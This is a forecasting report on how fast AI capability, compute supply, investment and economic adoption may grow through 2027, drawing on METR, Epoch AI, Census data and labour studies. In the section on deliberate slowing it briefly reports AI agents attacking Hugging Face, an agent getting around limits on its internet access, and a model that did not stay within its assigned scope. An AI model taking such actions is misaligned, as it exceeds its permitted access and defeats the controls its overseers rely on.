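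Burtsev assumed delays of 0.3, 0.5 and 1 year for different scenarios rather than measuring them. In his fastest scenario, AI goes from AGI to superintelligence in about five months, compared with 72 years without feedback. He places both milestones at arbitrary points on his scale, so these times are not forecasts.

In the scenario, the delay is six months and the whole transition takes five, so the systems that speed up research during the transition all date from before AGI. Long rounds slow down compounding, but they don't guarantee a gradual transition, because the gains already on their way may be large enough to make it abrupt.

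### Improvement without a new training run

Developers can improve an existing model without a new training run by giving it better tools, improving how it keeps track of earlier work (context management) or letting it do more computation for each answer. Ord estimates that designing better software around a model can take seconds, compared with months for designing better training and decades for replacing today's most advanced chipmaking machines.

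GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the software around a model can affect its results. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the model scored 62.7% on 3 September 2026 with the foundation's standard software. It scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's context-management features. The foundation considers the lower score the fair one for comparing models from different companies.

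This was only one benchmark, and better context management may help unusually much on it because a system has to remember what it has already tried. OpenAI may also have trained Astra to use these features, in which case another model would gain less from them. The two scores don't show how quickly anyone can build such software, since OpenAI's staff may have worked on it for months. The best score on this benchmark was below 1% in March, and new models have contributed more than software to the rise since then.

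Using more computation per answer improves results within minutes, but the gains soon shrink. Suppose a system solves a certain kind of problem in 30% of attempts, each attempt is independent, and a computer can check the answers. Ten attempts raise the chance of success to 97% (1 − 0.7^10), and another ten add less than three percentage points. If the number of chips is fixed, making ten attempts at every problem means working on only a tenth as many problems at once.

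Ord expects improvements to the surrounding software to run out too if the model stays the same. Suppose AI rewrites this software every day, and each rewrite closes half of the remaining gap to the best that the model can do. After a week it has closed 99% of the gap, and further rewrites achieve almost nothing until a better model arrives. Progress is then quick after each new model and slow until the next. The better software might shorten that wait by helping researchers build the next model.

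Developers can also continue training an existing model, for example by reinforcement learning on new tasks. This takes less time than starting again, and it could explain why Anthropic finished its models so close together. Ord wants companies to report generation times for initial training and this later stage separately. If most improvement can come from the later stage, weeks is a more realistic minimum for one round than months.

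### What a transition within days would require

A transition within days could happen through many rounds of improvement, each taking hours. Rounds that short can't currently include a large training run. Only changes to the software around a model and to the amount of computation are known to work that fast. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are evidence that one such change can have a large effect, but a transition would need a long series of them, each building on the last. Ord's argument that the gains run out is plausible, though he offers no experiment to support it.

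People would also have to stop approving each step. If a person needs one working day to review each change, ten rounds take two weeks even if AI does everything else instantly. Anthropic has not reached that point, since AI there still mainly assists people.

Experiments would have to produce useful results within hours on the chips a company already has. METR tentatively found no major bottleneck at Anthropic, but that is only weak support for this, since progress can continue for a year with experiments that take weeks. Returns to research would also have to stay high through all these rounds, although ideas usually get harder to find.

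The other possibility is one enormous step, such as the missing insight in Bostrom's fast scenario. The jump to Claude Mythos Preview is much smaller than that, even if it did bring eight months of progress in two. A better training method would normally need a training run before it produced a better model. But a company can train a model in private for three months and release it in a day, so the public could experience a sudden transition that took months to produce.

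## Whether fast growth can continue for the next twelve months

Forecasts of a rapid transition in 2027 assume that AI companies will keep getting more chips, electricity, money, training data and research ideas. METR saw no sign that Anthropic would run short of computing power, data or ideas within a year, though it had little confidence in that view. Public records, which cover more of the industry, suggest that supply can keep growing quickly through 2027 but will probably slow between 2028 and the early 2030s.

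### Chips and memory

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate it doubles every nine months. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* gives a faster rate, but its data begin in 2022 and so include 2023, when sales grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

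A fall in sales would take time to affect the total, because chips bought earlier keep working. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Suppose sales grow 2.5 times in 2026 and no chips wear out. Growth in 2027 then depends on that year's sales:

| Chip sales in 2027 compared with 2026 | Growth of the total stock during 2027 |
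|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2.6x |
| The same | 1.6x |
| Half | 1.3x |

The leading laboratories' computing power can grow faster than the world's total if they take a larger share of it. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. If a company started with 10% of the world's total and kept growing fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold a year, it would hold 16% after one year and need every chip in the world after about five.

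Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, has already ordered much of what it needs for 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that the company has promised suppliers $390 billion for components and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion two quarters earlier. Nvidia expects to use about $272 billion of that by late January 2028. Most of the latest increase comes from multiyear contracts for memory. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said demand still exceeds supply, so shortages already limit growth.

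Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by 75% in the fiscal year that ends in January 2028. Whether that is enough to keep computing power growing at its present rate depends on prices. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, says that the cost of a given amount of computing power fell by about 30% a year over the past decade. If it falls by 30% again, 75% more spending would buy 2.5 times as much computing power (1.75 / 0.7), which matches the present rate of growth, but it would buy only 1.75 times as much if prices stay flat.

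Recent prices make the lower figure more plausible than it would have been a year ago. The rent for an H100, a chip from 2022, rose by 50% between December 2025 and July 2026. Nvidia also plans to raise prices to help cover its rising costs. Newer chips still tend to do more work per dollar than older ones, so the result will probably fall between the two figures.

### Electricity and data centres

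The record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Cottier (2026) found in *Largest AI Data Center* that the record for computing capacity doubled every seven months. Together, these rates imply that computing per watt at the record sites rises about 43% a year, so electricity supply doesn't have to grow as fast as computing power.

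Data centres across the industry are still short of power and advanced chips, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). Companies have responded by reserving sites years ahead. Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026) cites a quarterly filing by Alphabet, Google's parent company, which has signed $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that have not yet started. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion for a campus in Ohio that OpenAI will lease for 20 years.

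A building can open late even when its lease is signed. If a site due in mid-2027 gets its power six months late, its chips will contribute almost nothing before 2028. Such delays are the most likely way for electricity to slow progress within the year.

### Money

Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on equipment and buildings in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). Its operations brought in $42.3 billion, so it ran a deficit of $9.1 billion, its second in a row. It raised $28.7 billion by issuing debt and $12.4 billion by selling shares.

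Alphabet can afford this for now, because its $265 billion of cash and marketable securities would cover a deficit of that size for seven years. Its chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, expects capital spending to rise significantly in 2027, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026). Analysts cited in Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) expect the deficits to last until the quarter ending September 2027. Alphabet would also find it hard to cut spending quickly, because it has $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, including chips, servers, electricity and video rights.

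Smaller companies depend more on investors' patience, and therefore on revenue. Wiblin estimates that the AI data centres built in 2026 will have to bring in about $600 billion a year to earn a good return. The leading AI developers now bring in about $100 billion a year, according to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide from a career-advice nonprofit. If revenue keeps tripling each year, it will reach $600 billion in about twenty months, but by then companies will have built more data centres, which will also have to pay for themselves. Disappointing sales in early 2027 could therefore lead investors to cut funding for 2028, though most of the chips for 2027 would still arrive.

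### Training data and reinforcement-learning tasks

Human-written text is the input closest to running out. *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the largest collections of text contain much less useful material than their size suggests, and that repeating the same text gives smaller gains.

Reinforcement learning reduces the need for new text. A developer can have a model attempt 100,000 mathematics problems, then train the next model on the correct solutions. The better model solves harder problems, and those solutions become new training material. Because computers can check answers in mathematics and programming, a shortage of data is unlikely to stop progress in either field in 2027.

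Training AI in business strategy or writing takes longer and costs more than training it in programming. AI can grade some of the answers, since judging a strategy is easier than inventing one, but unreliable grading will reward the wrong answers. A shortage of good tasks could therefore slow progress in these areas within the year, even if programming scores keep rising.

### Algorithms

80,000 Hours estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result about tenfold every two years, or roughly threefold a year. The computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. Together, these trends raise "effective compute", the combined benefit of more computing power and better methods, about twelvefold a year.

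Slower chip growth would reduce growth in effective compute only modestly. If training compute grew by a factor of only 2.5 in the next year, effective compute would grow by a factor of 7.5 instead of 12. That is 2.9 doublings instead of 3.6, or about a fifth fewer. The loss would be larger if researchers also ran fewer experiments and found fewer improvements.

More researchers have helped too. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in March 2025. 80,000 Hours thinks the research workforce can easily keep growing until the end of the decade. If so, a shortage of people is unlikely to slow progress in 2027.

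### Limits expected around 2030

80,000 Hours expects all the main sources of progress to last until at least 2028, with harder limits soon afterwards.

| Input | What could slow it within twelve months | Harder limit later |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Shortages of memory and manufacturing capacity | The pace of building chip factories from about 2028, and of making lithography machines from 2029 |
| Electricity | Late connections and unfinished sites | Another tenfold increase by 2030 would take 40% or more of US electricity |
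| Money | Investors losing patience | Training runs 100 times larger than those possible in 2028 would require trillions of dollars |
| Data | Too few good tasks in fields where answers are hard to check | New human text runs out by about the end of the decade |
| Algorithms | Too few chips for experiments | A shortage of new researchers in the early 2030s |

AI chips' share of the world's most advanced chip production has risen to about half, taking over much of the capacity that used to make mobile phones. If annual sales of AI computing power keep growing 2.5 times a year and each chip improves by 30% a year, the number of AI chips made has to double in about thirteen months. AI would then need all of today's advanced capacity around the end of 2027. Any capacity that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading chips, adds before then would postpone that date.

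After that, growth depends on new factories, which need lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon. One company, ASML, makes the most advanced ones. 80,000 Hours thinks that even at full effort, ASML might make only enough machines for chip production to grow by 20% a year from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, computing power would grow by about 50% a year. Progress that used to take two years would then take three to five.

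An invasion of Taiwan could stop the supply of new chips much sooner. In February 2025, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of an invasion before 2030 at 25%, which is about 6% a year if the risk is spread evenly. Companies could still use the chips they already had, so progress would slow but not stop at once.

### Why one year is easier to forecast than ten

A forecast of next year's computing power rests mostly on orders that companies have already placed, but the same trend cannot continue for ten years. If the power used by the largest data centre kept doubling every ten months, it would grow 2.3-fold in one year and about 4,100-fold in ten. Starting from one gigawatt, it would by then exceed the whole world's electricity use today.

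Forecasts of capability are less certain even for one year, because they are based on a few models and are sensitive to the doubling time. According to 80,000 Hours, the best models could complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time in September 2026. The table projects that task length forward at several growth rates, counting a month of work as 167 hours.

| Doubling time | Growth in twelve months | 80% horizon in September 2027 | When it reaches a month of work |
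|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16x | 48 hours | Early 2028 |
| 4 months | 8x | 24 hours | August 2028 |
| 5 months | 5.3x | 16 hours | Early 2029 |
| 7 months | 3.3x | 10 hours | Early 2030 |

If the doubling time lengthens from four months to five, the year's growth falls by a third, and AI becomes able to do month-long tasks about half a year later.

The starting point is uncertain too. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 covered a thirteenfold range, which is wider than the eightfold growth that a four-month doubling time would produce in a year.

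### What company leaders expect

Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on the company's earnings call of 28 October 2026 that he "would expect the next twelve months to see continued acceleration because of RSI" (recursive self-improvement), as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). He also called the Gemini 4 Argon model a "huge point of inflection" for software engineering at Google.

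He gave no figure for the acceleration. The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reports that teams working on Chrome, advertising and Search used Argon to ship 35% more code with 30% fewer errors. Those teams build products rather than AI models, so the figures are only indirect evidence that AI is speeding up AI research.

Other leaders have made broader predictions. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in June 2026 that AGI was "only a few years out". Amodei said in January that AI would surpass people at essentially everything within a few years if exponential progress continued. Altman said in July that people were already in the singularity.

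All of them have a commercial interest in such predictions. Pichai was speaking to investors about spending that had pushed Alphabet into deficit, and the company's shares fell by more than 10% that evening. Nvidia sells the chips that a boom would require. These companies' purchase commitments are better evidence of what they believe, because they will lose a great deal if demand falls. The commitments show that they expect to sell or use more AI in 2027, which could happen even if research doesn't speed up.

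### The case for a slowdown

Toby Ord expects progress to become more expensive even if companies can keep getting chips. Each further gain of the same size tends to require multiplying computing power again, so costs rise exponentially. In 2024 and 2025, companies avoided much of that cost because they were scaling up reinforcement learning from a very small base.

Suppose a company uses 100 units of computing power on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data, and 10 on reinforcement learning. Expanding reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total from 110 to 200, a 1.8-fold increase. Another tenfold expansion raises it from 200 to 1,100, a 5.5-fold increase. The second expansion requires far more additional computing power than the first, even if it brings no larger gain.

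Ord expected progress to slow only slightly in 2026 and more clearly from 2027. He thought scaling might matter about half as much as before, but he didn't predict that progress would run at half speed. He also acknowledged that researchers could find something new to scale.

80,000 Hours agrees that reinforcement learning now uses most of the computing power for training, so the amount it uses can no longer grow much faster than the total. But it expects researchers to find new methods, as they did in 2024, when reasoning models appeared just as the gains from pretraining seemed to be fading. Another such method could arrive in 2027, but the timing of earlier methods is a weak basis for predicting the year.

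Pretraining may also speed up again. A forum comment titled *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* predicted that new hardware would let Google and Anthropic build the next size of model in late 2026 or early 2027, and that training compute would keep growing fairly quickly until 2029–2031. Claude Mythos Preview may have been an early example of this kind of scaling, since the leading explanation for its unusually high scores is a much larger pretraining run.

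A related worry is that models have improved mainly by doing more computation for each answer, which customers pay for every time. Wiblin concluded in July that this extra computation had contributed less than many people believed. If he is right, developers can still make models better without making each answer much more expensive.

*Slowdown After 2028* makes the strongest prediction, that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Another increase in scale as large as the one since ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25 years. This would greatly affect a forecast of the 2030s but have very little effect on one that ends in late 2027. METR's report of faster progress at Anthropic up to October 2026 is evidence against a slowdown so far, but not against the later one Ord expected.

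### Deliberate slowing

Companies can also choose to slow down, and in 2026 some did. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

In September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI announced a wider pause that covered other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the scope it was given. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, two to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 had been due. The delay to OpenAI's research could have been shorter or longer, because a release date doesn't show when training resumed.

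By July, more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the frontier*, according to Wiblin. The statement calls for an international effort to develop technical and political tools for managing the speed of AI development. In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, but neither promise limits how fast a company can train models.

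Governments have not imposed such a limit either. Donald Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Days later, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with him on internal controls and outside audits. The United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI. The European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

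Since then, Google has put Gemini 4 Carbon through voluntary testing recommended by the US government and planned to offer it first to selected cybersecurity experts. Such testing delays public use more than it delays research.

A pause of a few weeks would change a twelve-month forecast only slightly. The table assumes that all progress stops during the pause and then resumes at its old rate.

| Length of pause | Growth in a year, doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
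|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3x | 8x | 17x |
| 2 weeks | 3.1x | 7.4x | 15x |
| 6 weeks | 2.9x | 6.3x | 12x |
| 6 months | 1.8x | 2.8x | 4.1x |

At a four-month doubling time, a two-week pause reduces the year's growth by as much as lengthening each doubling by about five days. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 54 days wide, so uncertainty about the trend matters much more than a short pause.

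Real pauses would usually slow progress less than the table suggests, because new chips keep arriving and researchers can work on methods the pause doesn't cover. If one company stops while an equally advanced rival continues, the best available AI improves as fast as before. A pause slows progress more if the company also stops using its best models for research, as OpenAI's September restrictions on tool use may have required.

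Only a long pause by several leading companies would change the forecast greatly. Forecasters can't use past trends in chips or test scores to estimate how likely a pause is, because it is a political decision that the forecast itself may influence. They therefore often leave it out. 80,000 Hours gives a 40% chance of AI with transformative effects within the next few years "absent a major pause", and the AI Futures Project also assumes no major slowdown.

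The overall probability of a milestone is lower than its probability assuming no slowdown. If a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance in 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it that year, the overall chance is 48% (0.8 × 60%).

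## How fast new capability has reached firms and workers

Even if AI keeps improving through 2027 at its present rate, it will change most people's work only when their employers adopt it. By early October 2026, about a quarter of American firms used AI, up from about a sixth eleven months earlier. The share of firms using AI shows little about how much work it does in them.

### What the adoption figures count

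The US Census Bureau surveys 1.2 million businesses in groups of 200,000, one group every two weeks, so each business answers once every twelve weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services". It now asks about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve 2026). A bakery that uses AI only to write advertisements counts under the new wording but might not have counted under the old one, so results from before and after the change are not comparable.

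The share of firms using AI, as measured by the old question, rose from 3–5% in late 2023 to 7–13% in September 2025, depending on firm size. The share of all firms, as measured by the new question, rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's page that republishes Census data, is the source for these last two figures. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share at 17% to 20% from December to early May, so more than half of the rise since November came after early May.

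Firms used to overestimate how quickly they would adopt AI. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed's account of a government working paper. Their forecasts have since become more accurate, though recent ones have been slightly too low. Between December and May, 20% to 23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and the share using it in October is already above that range.

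Other surveys give much higher shares because they ask different people about different kinds of use. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the Census figures with a survey of individuals, who may use AI at work without their employer reporting it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weights firms by number of employees, which raises the share because large firms use AI more. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs survey of small firms whose owners had been through the bank's training programme.

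| Source | Share using AI | Who is counted | What counts as use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, October 2026 | 24.6% | US firms | Any business function, in the past two weeks |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, around the end of 2025 | 32%, against 18% unweighted | US firms, weighted by employment | Any business function |
| Allen, November 2025 | 41% | Individuals in the US | Generative AI for work |
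| Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | 69% | Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Active use |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | 86% | Small US firms from its programme | Any use by the business |

AI use can be widespread but limited. The executives in the four-country survey used AI an average of 1.5 hours a week, and only 15% of the firms in the Goldman Sachs survey had fully integrated it into their core operations.

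*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people, conducted in May and June by the consultancy McKinsey, on how far companies have moved beyond trials of AI. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share among smaller companies stayed at 22%. The share of respondents who said AI had improved their company's operating earnings also stayed at 37%, although 80% said it had made them personally more productive.

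The flat 37% is weaker evidence of stagnation than it appears, because a company whose gain grew from 1% of earnings to 4% would answer "yes" in both years. Larger gains would have raised the share of respondents who credit AI with at least 5% of earnings and call its impact significant, but that share has stayed at about 6%.

80,000 Hours estimates that the leading AI developers have about $100 billion in annual revenue, but much of that total rests on unaudited company statements. Customers may also be paying for experiments that they later abandon. Weekly user figures for OpenAI's ChatGPT count people regardless of how much they use it, so a person who asks for one recipe counts as much as an engineer who runs agents all day.

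### From code to software that people use

Programmers leave detailed records, so researchers can trace a gain from the first line of code to the finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code. They identified when each developer first used an AI tool and matched that person with a developer who was similarly active exactly one year earlier. They used earlier activity for comparison because developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

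They compared three generations of coding tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents complete a task without supervision. The table shows how much each kind of output had increased 21 to 30 weeks after a developer adopted the tool.

| Stage of production | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
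|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% | 34% | about 180% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 11% | 65% | 72% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | about 50% |
| Releases (published versions) | 10% | 20% | not measured | about 30% |

Comparing the 180% rise in commits with the 30% rise in releases slightly exaggerates how much the gain shrinks between the two, because the commit figure includes work by autonomous agents, which can't publish releases themselves. Without those agents, commits still rise by about 145% and releases by 30%. The effect on releases was 29% for people who adopted Anthropic's Claude Code and close to zero for those who adopted OpenAI's Codex or GitHub's own interactive agent.

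People who adopt a new tool may be starting a busy period. To check, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and the programming tool Docker raised them by about 23%, compared with 109% for interactive agents. Busy periods therefore seem to explain only a small part of the result.

Their explanation for the shrinking gains is that people still have to review, combine and publish what AI writes. In their model, if one stage produces A times as much as before and human effort stays the same, the next stage produces

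[0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3)

times as much. They chose the numbers to fit the results for autocomplete. Even unlimited code would then raise output at the next stage by at most 59%, and after all five later stages releases would rise by only about 9%. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, which is above that ceiling, because they also help with later stages. The loss between code and releases could therefore shrink as AI takes over more of the process.

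The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, less in Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. But Demirer and colleagues found that total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise on any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The study leaves out software that companies write for themselves, which may matter more than it used to. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had built something with AI coding tools instead of buying it.

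### One company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

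AI probably caused only part of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI made developers 1.46 times as productive on this measure. Two stricter methods give gains of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though they may understate an effect that grows with use.

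The extra work then piled up at code review. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to undo their changes more often, but counting undone changes would not reveal every defect. The company paid for AI tools without limits on use, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound rather than typical of the industry.

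Its spending shows that an AI company's revenue from a customer can grow much faster than the customer's useful output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. Some of that money replaced spending on Cursor, another coding tool.

The two studies differ on why the gains from coding agents grow over time. Demirer and colleagues mainly credit the improved models that companies released during the study. The study by He and colleagues found that gains rose with each developer's accumulated use, but could not separate this from the effect of new models. If better models are the main cause, a large advance could raise output within weeks of its release. If people have to learn new ways of working, even a far better model may take months to have its full effect.

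### Young workers in exposed jobs

Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) calculated this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* from payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, young workers' employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025.

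The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Total employment at these firms rose by 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of jobs grew by 4%.

Some evidence points to AI as a cause. Young people's employment fell in occupations where Claude users mostly have it do tasks for them, but not where they mostly use it to help with their own work. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research notes that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young workers in AI-exposed occupations in both the United States and Britain.

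Education could explain much of the gap instead. In a separate comparison, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves this difference to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well leaves 8 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Adjusting for remote work alone still leaves 15 points. A weak job market for graduates would produce this pattern, but so would AI that is best at the kind of knowledge people learn at college.

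The timing also suggests that AI is not the only cause. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and SIEPR dates the start of the weaker hiring to 2022. In late 2023, only 3–5% of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. AI is therefore unlikely to explain the earliest part of the gap, but it is a more plausible explanation for the gap's growth since 2025.

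Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in their payroll data. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes several other prominent studies that combine exposure scores with employment records. An exposure score estimates what AI could do in an occupation, so it can't show whether a particular employer used AI and then hired fewer people.

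Nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not changed employment or productivity at their firm over three years. This is compatible with the payroll data because the affected group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the payroll sample, and 57% of them were in the exposed occupations in 2022. A 19% shortfall among those exposed young workers is about 1% of all jobs.

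Companies have also expected more job cuts than they made. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, and about half as many reported a reduction at the end of that year. This year 39% expect a reduction.

### Where adoption has been fast

AI use has grown much faster in software than the national average. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote 29–30% of new Python functions by American programmers at the end of 2024, two and a half years after GitHub launched its first widely used AI tool. By early 2026, about a year after its release, Claude Code alone made more than 5% of all public commits on GitHub.

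AI use is even further ahead inside AI companies. By Anthropic's own ratings, the share of its research that Claude leads rose by about 25 percentage points in six months. By comparison, the share of American firms that use AI for anything rose by about 7 points in eleven months.

Even that national rate is fast by historical standards. If the Census figure keeps rising by about 8 points a year, half of American firms will use AI by late 2029, or around the end of 2028 if adoption follows the usual S-shaped curve. Factories were slower to electrify, but the comparison exaggerates AI's lead because the two measures differ. A firm counts as an AI user even if it applies AI to only one small task, whereas electrification was measured by the share of factory power that electric motors supplied.

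These figures support part of the case for gradual change. Firms have taken up AI quickly, but few report higher earnings, and most of the extra code has not become software that more people use. The figures don't yet show that the full adjustment will take the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The coding agents in these studies came out in 2025, and firms that reorganise around them may need several years before their earnings improve.

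Slow adoption across the economy is also poor evidence about how fast AI improves inside a lab. In the year that the Census figure rose from 17% to 25%, METR judged that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled. Slow adoption would hold back research mainly by reducing the revenue and investment that pay for chips.

### How a sudden change would show up

An abrupt transition would show up differently in each series, and in some only long after it began. The delays in the table below start when a much better system becomes available to customers, unless otherwise noted.

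| Series | Recent pace | Sign of an abrupt change | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census survey | About 0.3 points per survey | A rise of several points between surveys | Three to five weeks after firms start using the system |
| Payroll records | Young workers' gap widened by 4 points in eleven months | Several points in one or two months, or a gap among older workers | Two months for publication, plus the time firms take to change their hiring |
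| McKinsey survey | No rise in the share reporting higher earnings | A jump in that share, or in gains of at least 5% | From about two months to more than a year |
| Software releases and app use | Releases up 30%, app use flat | Releases growing as fast as code, with more downloads | Half a year or more |
| AI developers' revenue | Roughly tripling each year | Much faster growth | Weeks, if companies disclose it |

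The fastest official series could miss the most important change, which is how much firms rely on AI. A firm that used AI to draft emails in May and to run half its operations in November would answer "yes" to the Census Bureau both times. Averaging also makes a sudden rise look gradual. In the twelve-week average that Willison uses for firms of different sizes, a jump of 12 points would appear as six rises of 2 points.

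Employment would respond slowly if firms cut hiring rather than staff, as they have so far. If 3% of a group's workers left each month and employers replaced none of them, the group's employment would fall by 3% in the first month and by 17% after six months. Mass dismissals would show up sooner, in the first payroll records published afterwards.

Revenue would probably react first, but a chip shortage could hold it down even as demand rose sharply. Higher prices could also raise revenue without AI doing any more work.

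None of these series would change while a company used its best system only internally. Suppose a company fully automated its research in January 2027 and released the resulting model in late June. The Census survey could pick up new users by late July or August, and payroll records might show weaker hiring by the end of the year. If McKinsey kept to this year's schedule, it would already have finished its 2027 survey, so its figures would not reflect the new model until August 2028, nineteen months after the breakthrough.
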